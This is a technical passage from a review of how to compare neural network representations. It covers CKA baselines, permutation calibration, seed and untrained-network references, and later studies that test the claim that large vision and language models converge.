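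Shah and Khosla compute each cost by solving a similar problem for the units of the two layers, matching units whose activations correlate over the inputs. They then use the matched units and layers to reconstruct the first network's activations on held-out inputs. The final score is the average correlation between the real and reconstructed activations. Unlike CKA, this score can change when one representation is rotated.

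They applied the method to small Llama and Qwen language models, using 2,552 texts. For one comparison, they matched each layer separately to its best counterpart. For another, they shuffled the layer weights at random but kept the best matching of units for each pair of layers.

| Models | Optimal transport | Best match per layer | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
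| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.494 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.380 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.346 | 0.374 |

Optimal transport scored highest for every pair, but on average only about 0.02 above random layers. Random layers beat the best match per layer in four of the six comparisons. Choosing the right layers therefore contributed little to the scores. Shah and Khosla expected the random version to do reasonably well because it still matches the units. Skip connections may also explain this. They carry the same units' activations through many layers, so a good match for a unit in one layer may also work in another. Part of optimal transport's advantage over the best-match rule may come from combining several layers, which the random version also does.

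The matching was more orderly than these scores might suggest. Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although nothing in the method required this. The best-match rule gave a much noisier pattern. The orderly matching supports the idea that the networks process information in a common order. But optimal transport picks the matching with the best total score even if others score almost as well, so a clear diagonal pattern is weak evidence that corresponding layers are much more similar than others.

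Layer choice made a larger difference in brain recordings, where brain regions take the place of layers. Shah and Khosla matched seven visual regions between pairs of people who had seen the same 1,000 pictures. Matching by optimal transport gave scores of 0.197 to 0.244, and the best-match rule gave almost the same scores, but matching regions at random gave 0.109 to 0.135. Brain regions have no equivalent of a shared set of units that persists from one region to the next, which may be why a wrong match lowers the score more.

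For vision transformers, allowing rotation mattered more than the choice of matching rule. Without rotation, optimal transport beat the best-match rule in only five of ten comparisons. When Shah and Khosla let each layer rotate before matching its units, optimal transport beat it in all ten. The optimal transport score between ViT-MAE Base and Huge, two sizes of the same image model, rose from 0.149 to 0.788. Shah and Khosla did not test rotation on language models because it required too much computation.

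Giving every layer equal weight also has a drawback. In the matrix for A and C, the two middle layers score 0.9, but one-to-one matching pairs A's middle layer with C's first layer, at a score of 0.4, because this frees C's middle layer for A's first layer and gives the highest total. If one network has many redundant layers, the equal-weight rule requires all of them to be matched with layers in the other network, including layers that have no real counterpart in the first.

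*From Layers to Networks* (2026) used tests from the ReSi benchmark to compare rules for choosing layers, judging each rule by how well the resulting similarity scores tracked differences between models' predictions. Combining several layers was especially useful for language transformers, though the best layers depended on the test. For vision networks with skip connections, a suitably processed final layer was often enough.

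## Which baselines give a score meaning

How strongly a CKA score suggests shared learning between two trained networks depends on the scores of other comparisons on the same inputs. A CKA of 0.40 for one pair can be better evidence than 0.70 for another, as in this invented example.

| Comparison | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| The two trained networks | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| The same networks, with one network's inputs shuffled | 0.05 | 0.05 |
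| Two untrained networks of the same designs | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| One of the networks and a network trained on another task | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Two copies of one network, trained from different seeds | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Shuffling lowers the first pair's score to 0.05, so the two networks are clearly related. But untrained networks are about as similar, and so is a network trained on another task. The score is therefore no evidence that training made the pair alike. The second pair scores well above all three baselines and almost as high as two copies of the same network.

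Each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Shuffle the rows of one representation matrix | Is there any relationship? |
| Random features | Replace the activations with random numbers of the same width | Is it size alone? |
| Untrained networks | Run networks with random weights on the same inputs | Did training add anything? |
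| Another task | Run networks of the same design, trained for a different purpose | Is it specific to the task? |
| Different-seed reference | Compare two copies trained from different random seeds | How high could the score go? |

### Shuffled inputs and random features

Shuffling the inputs and using random features both remove any relationship between the two representations, and debiased CKA is about zero for both. Ordinary CKA can give very different scores for the two baselines, because only shuffling preserves the correlations among a layer's units. In the earlier example of layers with 4,096 units and a participation ratio of 50, the shuffled baseline would be about 0.05 and the random-feature baseline about 0.80. A real score of 0.60 would then be far above the shuffled baseline but below the random-feature baseline. Random features are useful for testing a measure, but shuffled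 inputs are the better baseline for real activations.

For linear CKA, the average score over all possible shuffles has an exact formula. Shuffling matches each diagonal entry of $K$ with a random diagonal entry of $L$, and every other entry with a random entry off the diagonal. Since all the entries of a centered Gram matrix sum to zero, the numerator averages $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal. Dividing by the denominator of CKA gives

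$$\text{average shuffled CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_x\hat\gamma_y}}{n-1}$$

where $\hat\gamma_x$ and $\hat\gamma_y$ are the participation ratios computed from the $n$ inputs in the probe dataset.

In the small example with inputs a, b, c and e, the diagonals of the two Gram matrices sum to 8 and 12, so the CKA numerator averages $8\cdot12/3=32$ over all shuffles. The correct pairing also gives 32, so the CKA of 0.53 between networks A and B is the average for shuffled inputs. With inputs a, b, c and d, their CKA is 1, but 8 of the 24 possible orderings give 1 because they only turn or flip the square, so even a perfect score on four inputs is weak evidence of a relationship.

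Another check is to shuffle only some of the inputs. Murphy and colleagues shuffled an increasing share of the brain responses. For the primary visual cortex, similarity to the early layers of ResNet18 fell gradually. For the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, neither version of CKA changed, so there was no detectable relationship to remove. A real relationship should fade quickly, because each entry of the Gram matrix compares two inputs and stays correctly matched only if both remain in place. Shuffling half the inputs should therefore leave about a quarter of the debiased score.

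### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to run a statistical test and compute a rescaled score. Their procedure works for any similarity measure with a known maximum $s_{\max}$, which is usually 1.

1. Compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation matrix at random and recompute the score. Do this $K$ times.
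3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, usually 0.05. Sort the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores together from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up. With $K=200$, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Compute the p-value, which is the share of the $K+1$ scores that are at least as high as the observed one, counting the observed score itself:

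$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\geq s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

5. Compute the calibrated score:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the two representations are unrelated, the correct pairing is equivalent to another random pairing. Apart from ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the critical value is at most 10/201, or just under 5%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

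Suppose the observed score is 0.60 and the critical value is 0.50. The calibrated score is then $(0.60-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.20$. If the critical value were 0.10, the same observed score would give a calibrated score of 0.56.

The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a relationship, while the calibrated score measures its size. Two independent isotropic layers with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs have a CKA of about 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.0008. A score of 0.51 would be more than ten standard deviations above chance and have the smallest possible p-value, but its calibrated score would be only about 0.02.

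In simple cases, the calibrated score comes close to the CKA that one would measure with unlimited inputs. Suppose that two isotropic layers of width $d$ have a true CKA of $c$. With $n$ inputs, the expected ordinary CKA is approximately

$$\frac{c+d/n}{1+d/n}$$

and setting $c=0$ gives the average shuffled score. Putting these two values into the calibration formula, with the average shuffled score in place of $\tau$, gives exactly $c$. With 1,024 units, 1,024 inputs and a true CKA of 0.20, the observed score is 0.60 and the shuffled average is 0.50, as in the example above. This explains why Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The match is worse for layers with very different participation ratios. With ratios of 10 and 1,000 and 1,000 inputs, the calibrated score would be about a quarter too low.

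Calibrated scores from different measures are still not directly comparable. Taking the square root of every CKA score would preserve their order and so leave the p-value unchanged. But it would raise the observed score from 0.60 to 0.77 and the critical value from 0.50 to 0.71, so the calibrated score would rise from 0.20 to 0.23.

Gröger and colleagues also tried other ways of rescaling. Subtracting the average shuffled score worked well, whether or not they also stretched the result to keep the maximum at 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores was less reliable when those scores had a lopsided distribution. Dividing this way also makes the result depend heavily on sample size, because the standard deviation shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

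### Error rate, power and cost

Gröger and colleagues measured the test's error rate on pairs of independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. They drew the entries from normal distributions and from distributions with more extreme values. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, the test found a relationship in at most about 5% of cases, as intended.

To test its power, meaning how often it detects a real relationship, they added a shared signal to both matrices. The detection rate rose rapidly with signal strength. Signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals along a single direction.

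The test can detect very small relationships. By the same approximation as before, for isotropic layers with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs, a true CKA of about 0.003 would exceed the critical value half the time. Significant results are therefore common for networks that receive related inputs. All 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues compared passed the test.

They recommend at least 200 shuffles. Across 50 repetitions, the critical value stabilized at about 50 shuffles, but calibrated scores for unrelated representations needed 100 to 200 to settle near zero. Shuffling takes little computation for measures based on Gram matrices or neighbor lists, because the researcher computes these once and only reorders them for each shuffle. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for mutual nearest neighbors.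 Procrustes distance and the CCA family are slower because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

### Calibrating a maximum over layers

If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, the shuffled data must go through the same search.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct pairing of inputs, and take the maximum.
2. Draw one random shuffle of the inputs and apply it to every layer of the second network. Recompute all the scores and take their maximum.
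3. Repeat step 2 $K$ times.
4. Compute the critical value, p-value and calibrated score as before, using the maxima in place of the individual scores.

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighboring layers. With a separate shuffle for each pair of layers, the scores would vary more independently, so their maximum would usually be too high and the test too strict. Testing each pair against its own critical value would be too lenient, because about 7 of the 144 pairs from two unrelated 12-layer networks would exceed their critical values by chance.

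The calibrated maximum can still miss a real relationship if layers have different baselines. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers, each with a participation ratio of 400, have a CKA of about 0.29. Suppose the same networks also contain two related layers, each with a participation ratio of 20, which have a CKA of 0.20 and a shuffled baseline of 0.02. The maximum is about 0.29 with or without shuffling, so the test does not detect the relationship.

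The proof by Gröger and colleagues covers any rule for combining scores, so researchers can change the rule. They can, for example, subtract each pair's average shuffled score before taking the maximum, or use debiased CKA. Either way, the shuffled data must go through the same steps as the unshuffled data.

### Inputs that come in groups

The guarantee on the error rate assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every pairing of inputs is equally likely if the representations are unrelated. This assumption fails when the inputs include related groups, such as frames from the same video, paraphrases of the same sentence or tokens from the same text.

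Suppose the probe dataset consists of 50 videos with 20 frames each. Both networks give all the frames of a video almost the same activations, but they arrange the videos in unrelated ways, with a participation ratio of 10. The 1,000 frames then amount to only 50 independent inputs, so the expected CKA is about $10/(10+50)\approx0.17$. Shuffling individual frames breaks up the videos and gives an average score of about 0.01. The test would indicate a relationship, although the networks' activations are similar only in grouping frames by video.

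Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Shuffling whole videos, with each video's frames kept together, would give an average of about 0.17 and correctly show that the networks do not arrange the videos alike. Shuffling only the frames within each video tests whether the networks represent the differences between those frames similarly. The same method works for images grouped into categories, where shuffling within each category keeps any similarity in how the networks arrange the categories in the baseline.

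### Passing the test without training

Two untrained networks can pass the permutation test, because both sets of activations depend on the inputs. For example, if two random linear layers of 1,024 units process 1,000 photographs with a participation ratio of 10, the earlier formula gives a CKA of about 0.99. Shuffling reduces it to about 0.01, so the calibrated score is still about 0.99. The untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* would also pass easily, because their nearest-neighbor overlap was far above chance.

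One experiment by Gröger and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fed the same normally distributed random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks. Ordinary CKA rose with width, but calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They concluded that calibration removes the similarity that comes from passing shared inputs through unrelated networks.

That conclusion does not extend to natural inputs. By the formula for random layers, the calibrated score should be about 0.5 if the random inputs had as many independent dimensions as the layers had units. The inputs would need about a hundred times as many dimensions as units to keep the score below 0.01. Gröger and colleagues do not state how many dimensions their inputs had, but natural photographs have a low participation ratio, which means they have far fewer effective dimensions than the layers have units.

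Shuffling removes both the similarity that two networks learned and the similarity that any two networks would have because they received the same inputs. Passing the permutation test is therefore evidence that the networks are related, but not that the relationship was learned. To find out whether training contributed, a researcher also needs the score for untrained networks on the same inputs.

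Training changes a layer's participation ratio, so width and sample size can inflate the trained and untrained scores by different amounts. Researchers should therefore compare debiased or calibrated scores. Even then, the trained networks may have learned something in common when an untrained pair scores as high as they do, as the randomized ResNets showed.

### Which random network to use

The method used to make the random networks can reverse the result, as it did for block 3 in the ResNet tests by Cui and colleagues.

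Fresh initialization means drawing new weights from the same distribution as the network's weights before training. It is the natural choice for measuring the total effect of training. Training also changes the typical size of the weights, so a difference from this baseline may reflect weight size as well as learned features. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales activations using stored averages, the researcher also has to decide whether to recompute those averages, because the trained network's averages may not suit the random one.

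Shuffling a trained network's weights within each layer destroys their arrangement but keeps their sizes. Training changes both, so a shuffled network is not equivalent to an untrained one, and it is the better baseline for testing whether the learned arrangement matters.

Adding noise to trained weights is the hardest baseline to interpret, because the result depends on the amount of noise. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the weights of two noisy copies of one network have a correlation of

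$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

When the noise has the same variance as the weights, the correlation between the copies' weights is 0.5, so the copies still share much of what the original network learned. When the noise has 400 times the variance, the correlation falls to about 0.002 and the copies share almost nothing the network learned. But their weights are also about 20 times larger than the originals, which can change how the network transforms its inputs. Added noise is more useful for studying how similarity changes as learned weights deteriorate than as a single baseline.

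For most studies, freshly initialized networks are the best default baseline, and networks with shuffled weights are a useful second check. If a pair of trained networks scores above one of these baselines but not the other, researchers should name the baseline in their conclusion.

One random pair is not enough, because scores vary from one draw of the weights to the next. As in the permutation test, the trained pair's score can be ranked against the scores of random pairs. If the trained pair's score came from the same distribution as the random ones, it would have a 1/20 chance of exceeding all 19 scores from independently drawn random pairs. The pairs must not share networks, because their scores would then not be independent.

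How clearly trained and untrained networks differ also depends on the similarity measure. Bo, Soni and colleagues compared 19 image networks in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), including randomized versions of AlexNet, ResNet and two kinds of vision transformer. They measured the separation between trained and untrained networks with d′, the difference between two groups of scores relative to the spread within them. Procrustes distance had an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression on one network's activations predicts the other's. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well. With such a flexible measure, two trained networks may score no higher than the untrained baseline even if training changed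 both considerably.

### Networks trained on another task

An untrained baseline shows whether training made two networks more alike, but not whether the task was responsible. Suppose two networks trained to identify flowers have a CKA of 0.70 on photographs of flowers, and two untrained networks score 0.20. If a flower network and a network trained to identify cars also score 0.70 on the same photographs, the similarity probably comes from features useful for both tasks, such as edges and colors. If that pair scores only 0.35, much of the similarity between the flower networks is specific to flowers.

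The networks trained on the other task should have the same architecture, a similar amount of training data and similar accuracy, and the probe dataset should stay the same. Otherwise one of these differences, rather than the task, may lower the score. The result also depends on how different the tasks are. For example, Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers were similar across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but those layers could still be specific to small pictures of everyday objects, which both datasets contain.

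Comparing against untrained networks and comparing against networks trained on different tasks can lead to different conclusions. Hermann and Lampinen's shape networks were barely more similar to each other than two untrained networks were, but the comparison across tasks showed that the tasks had clearly affected the representations.

### Different seeds as a yardstick

Comparing two copies of a network trained from different seeds gives the score to expect when the architecture, data and task are the same. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer and counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between seeds. The table shows how far the sentiment classifier's accuracy had fallen from its original 80% by that point.

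| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The layer has 768 components, so losing about 745 of them changed the linear CKA score no more than a change of seed did. A CKA difference no larger than that between seeds can therefore accompany a large loss of information.

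Under PWCCA, layer 7 of BERT differed more from layer 7 of a differently seeded network than from any other layer of its own network. A PWCCA baseline that compares the same layer across seeds would therefore be so low that very different layers of one network could exceed it. Under CKA, layer 7 of the differently seeded network was closer to the original layer 7 than layers 4 and 10 of the original network were. Procrustes distance distinguished the layers only when they were four or five positions apart.

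Some of the difference between seeds is real. Ding and colleagues analyzed 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same trained network, using different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. For each similarity measure, they tested whether copies that scored as less similar to the most accurate one also differed more from it in accuracy. They ran similar tests on networks that differed in other ways. The table gives the rank correlations for several of these tests.

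| What varied | Behavior tested | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment classification | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment classification | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

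PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed was a weakness in the comparison of layers, but it had the highest correlation for the fine-tuned copies, so part of that sensitivity reflected real differences in behavior. In the last two tests, all three measures largely failed to detect differences in accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that the combined effects of two kinds of seed are harder to account for.

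The different-seed reference is a typical score for networks trained in the same way, not the score of two functionally identical networks. It isn't an upper limit either, because two networks fine-tuned from the same trained weights start with the same features and can be more similar than two trained from scratch. The reference also depends on the probe dataset, the layers and the measure, so the researcher has to compute it under the same conditions as the score of interest, preferably for several pairs of seeds.

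### What calibration leaves open

A score can exceed every baseline and still be a poor guide to behavior. Bo and colleagues tested how well similarity measures track behavior on 20 image datasets, which included faces, flowers and altered ImageNet pictures. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, usually from the layer before the output, and compared the classifiers' decisions on new images. The comparisons included whether two networks made errors on the same images and whether they confused the same categories. For each dataset, they correlated the similarity scores for all pairs of networks with the pairs' average behavioral similarity.

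| Measure | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance (as a similarity) | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioral measures agreed with one another more than the representational measures did, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.58. Which networks look alike therefore depends more on the choice of representational measure than on the choice of behavioral measure.

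Calibration would not remove these differences between measures. If all pairs have about the same critical value, calibration subtracts the same number from every score and multiplies the results by the same factor. For scores above the critical value, this leaves the correlation with behavior unchanged. A calibrated CCA score would have a more meaningful zero point but would still track behavior poorly.

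The correlations of 0.70 and 0.66 may also overstate how well Procrustes distance and CKA predict behavior among trained networks. The set included untrained networks, which differed strongly from trained ones in behavior and on both measures, and this gap alone can raise the correlation. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on broad differences, such as trained versus untrained networks, and did not fully examine finer ones, such as different starting weights.

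The results also depend on how the researcher reads behavior from the activations. Bo and colleagues used linear classifiers that could use every unit, and they note that a readout from only a few units could favor other measures. Rotating a representation leaves CKA and Procrustes distance unchanged but can spread information from one unit over hundreds. A linear classifier on all the units could still recover that information, but a readout from a few might not.

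## A worked case: the claim that large models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the shared representation would describe the reality behind them. Later researchers reanalyzed the original 1,024 pictures and captions and reached different conclusions by changing the measure, the baseline or the inputs.

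### The theory and the first experiment

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world made up of separate events, where each event produces exactly one picture and one caption and no two events share either. Suppose that a network learns to recognize which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the inner product of its representations of $a$ and $b$ then equals, up to a constant,

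$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is large if $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than by chance. Because pictures and captions correspond one to one, the probabilities are the same for both. A picture network and a caption network therefore have the same Gram matrix up to a constant. Centering removes the constant, so the CKA between them would be 1.

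Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit how far their representations can converge.

Their main experiment compared vision and language models as follows.

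1. Take 1,024 pictures and their captions from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia.
2. Give the pictures to a vision transformer and the captions to a language model. In each layer, use the vision model's summary token and the average of the language model's tokens.
3. Cut off activation values above the 95th percentile, and scale the activations for each input to length 1.
4. Compute the mutual nearest-neighbor score with $k=10$ for every pair of layers, and report the maximum.

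The better a language model was at predicting web text, the higher its score with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned pictures, scored highest, but its score fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. The scores reached only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models. When they used CKA instead, they found only a very weak trend.

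### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so the CKA baseline could differ considerably from pair to pair. Under the approximation for independent isotropic layers, a vision layer with 768 units would have a CKA of about 0.46 with an unrelated language layer of 1,024 units, and 0.62 with one of 8,192 units. Larger language models also tend to be more capable, so width alone could make CKA rise with capability. The effect would be smaller in real layers, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions.

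To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, repeated the search over layers, and calibrated the maximum score. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (as a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Calibration barely changes the nearest-neighbor score because its baseline is low. With a critical value of about 0.01, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.15.

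Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only inputs very close to each other, and it showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. Two networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbors, but the reverse doesn't hold.

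Results for video were similar. Calibrated CKA between language models and four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, showed no trend with capability. The nearest-neighbor score rose with language-model capability for the two larger video models, but the two smaller ones seemed to limit alignment with every language model.

The calibrated result weakens the evidence from CKA more than the original argument, which relied mainly on nearest neighbors. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the calibrated maximum may have missed part of a real trend, because unrelated layers with high baselines can hide related ones. Gröger and colleagues caution that similarity has no known true scale, so they can report whether they find calibrated evidence for convergence but cannot prove convergence.

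### Neighbors and distances

CKA and the nearest-neighbor score differ in two ways. CKA uses all pairs of inputs and depends on the sizes of their similarities, while the nearest-neighbor score uses only close pairs and ignores how close they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison by Gröger and colleagues cannot show which difference matters. They designed four measures to separate the two differences.

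| Scale | Which inputs are linked | Links and their distances |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mKNN | mKNN, weighted by agreement in distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. One way to build it is to go through all pairs of inputs from closest to furthest, linking each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The overlap score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees, whatever their lengths.

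For example, suppose network A places inputs a, b, c and d on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Its tree links a to b, b to c, and c to d. Network B places a, b and c at the same points but d at −4, so its tree links d to a instead of to c. The trees share two of their three links, which gives a score of 0.67.

Chance overlap is much lower with more inputs. A tree contains $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so after shuffling, each link in one tree has a $2/n$ chance of appearing in the other. With 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.002.

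On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap and the nearest-neighbor score had a rank correlation of 0.968. After calibration, every pair was significantly similar on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that the models also converge in which inputs are linked at the global scale.

However, much of the spanning tree is local. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. That link is the input's shortest, so the input is still unconnected when the link comes up in the list. At most two inputs can share a nearest-neighbor link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the correlation between the two measures is therefore built in. Comparing only the longer links that join large groups of inputs would be a stronger test of global convergence. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures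 only one form of global structure.

Other evidence also suggests that the difference between local and global measures is not decisive, because a global measure can keep most of its trend after calibration. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, calibrated RSA and CKA for 19 language models from the original study, compared with the vision model DINOv2. The explained variance they report implies that RSA correlated at about 0.78 with performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while CKA correlated at about 0.46. Both measures are global, since they use all pairs of inputs, but RSA uses only the rank order of the distances.

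To test distances, You and colleagues kept the same links and gave each shared link a weight. They first divided all distances in each network by that network's 90th percentile. If the two networks then give a link the lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$, its weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller $\tau$ requires closer agreement. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau=1$, 0.39 for $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau=0.01$. The table gives the average share of the unweighted, calibrated score that remained after weighting.

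| $\tau$ | mKNN | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as $\tau$ gets smaller, as You and colleagues point out, so it is more informative that the increase with model capacity also weakened at both scales. The same happened when they replaced ordinary distances with an approximation of distances along a curved surface, and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

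A rough calculation suggests that the distances still agree moderately well. If the differences in log distance follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the average weight is $\tau/(\tau+m)$. With $m=0.16$, this gives 86%, 38% and 6%, almost exactly the results for nearest neighbors. Distances between shared neighbors would typically differ by about 17%. Whether that is close depends on how much neighbor distances vary. If nearly all neighbors are about equally far away, even randomly matched ones could agree to within 17%.

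The two scales differed clearly only under the strictest requirements. With $\tau=0.001$, all model pairs were still significantly similar by nearest neighbors, but only 85.3% by tree overlap. With $\tau=0.0001$, the shares fell to 89.7% and 40.2%. Statistical power could partly explain the difference, since the nearest-neighbor score uses 10,240 neighbor relations and the tree score only 1,023 links.

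### More pictures and captions

All these image–text comparisons used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, although Ciernik and colleagues had found that even the ranking of image networks can change from one dataset to another. Koepke and colleagues examined a different problem, that 1,024 pictures leave large gaps between neighbors. If the set contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both match one car with the other. If it contains thousands of cars, the vision model may match a car with one in the same pose, while the language model may match its caption with one that names the same make.

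They kept the original 1,024 inputs as queries and used each model to find their neighbors in much larger collections, with up to 1 million examples from WIT and 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images with captions. They removed near-duplicates first. The scores are for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Neighbors counted | 1,024 examples | 15 million examples |
|---|---|---|
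| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When the number of neighbors was kept at 1% of the collection's size, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. An example's broad neighborhood is therefore similar across models, but its closest neighbors overlap very little.

Chance agreement fell even faster than the scores. With ten neighbors, the score was about 14 times the chance level in the small collection and about 12,000 times in the largest. Koepke and colleagues give a ratio of about 800 for the largest collection, which would be consistent with 1 million examples. They argue that this ratio is irrelevant because identical representations would agree on neighborhoods of every size. That is a fair objection to the claim that models are approaching the same representation, but a score so far above chance still shows that the models share some fine detail.

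To check whether larger collections lower the score for any pair of models, they compared models of the same kind. With one neighbor, the score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2, up to 1 million examples. The score between vision and language models still fell as the collection grew when they used other models, when they used new captions of about 500 words, and when they chose the best layers again for each collection size.

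The trend with capability also depended on neighborhood size. Among 1 million examples, better language models no longer scored higher with DINOv2 when the neighborhood was ten examples, but they did when it was 1% of the examples. Ten neighbors were also about 1% of the collection in the original experiment. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is really agreement about broad categories.

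### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer models. They fitted a line relating benchmark performance to the nearest-neighbor score in the 19 older language models, then used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. They measured the quality of the predictions by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error of the line}}{\text{squared error of guessing the average}}$$

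where both errors are for the newer models. $R^2$ was 0.30 when they used performance on HellaSwag and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text. It was between −0.58 and −1.75 for four tests of reasoning and knowledge, so guessing the average would have worked better than the line.

$R^2$ can be negative even when the predictions are close. If the newer models all have similar scores, guessing their average is already accurate, so a small error in the line is enough to make $R^2$ negative. Smooth curves fitted to calibrated RSA and CKA are better evidence that alignment has leveled off, because they became flat over the range of the newer models.

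This test used the same four sizes of DINOv2 as its vision models throughout, while the hypothesis is about what happens as both kinds of model improve. Koepke and colleagues accept that a fixed vision model can limit the score, and they leave improving both kinds together to future work. Still, the score levels off with all four sizes.

### Several captions for one picture

Pictures and captions often don't match one to one. In WIT, 24.6% of the pictures have several captions. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions per picture and added them one at a time. The nearest-neighbor score with $k=10$ fell from 0.110 to 0.008, but CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. A caption's nearest neighbors were now other captions of the same picture, while the picture's nearest neighbors were still different pictures. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to a limitation of the measure,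 not to less similar representations.

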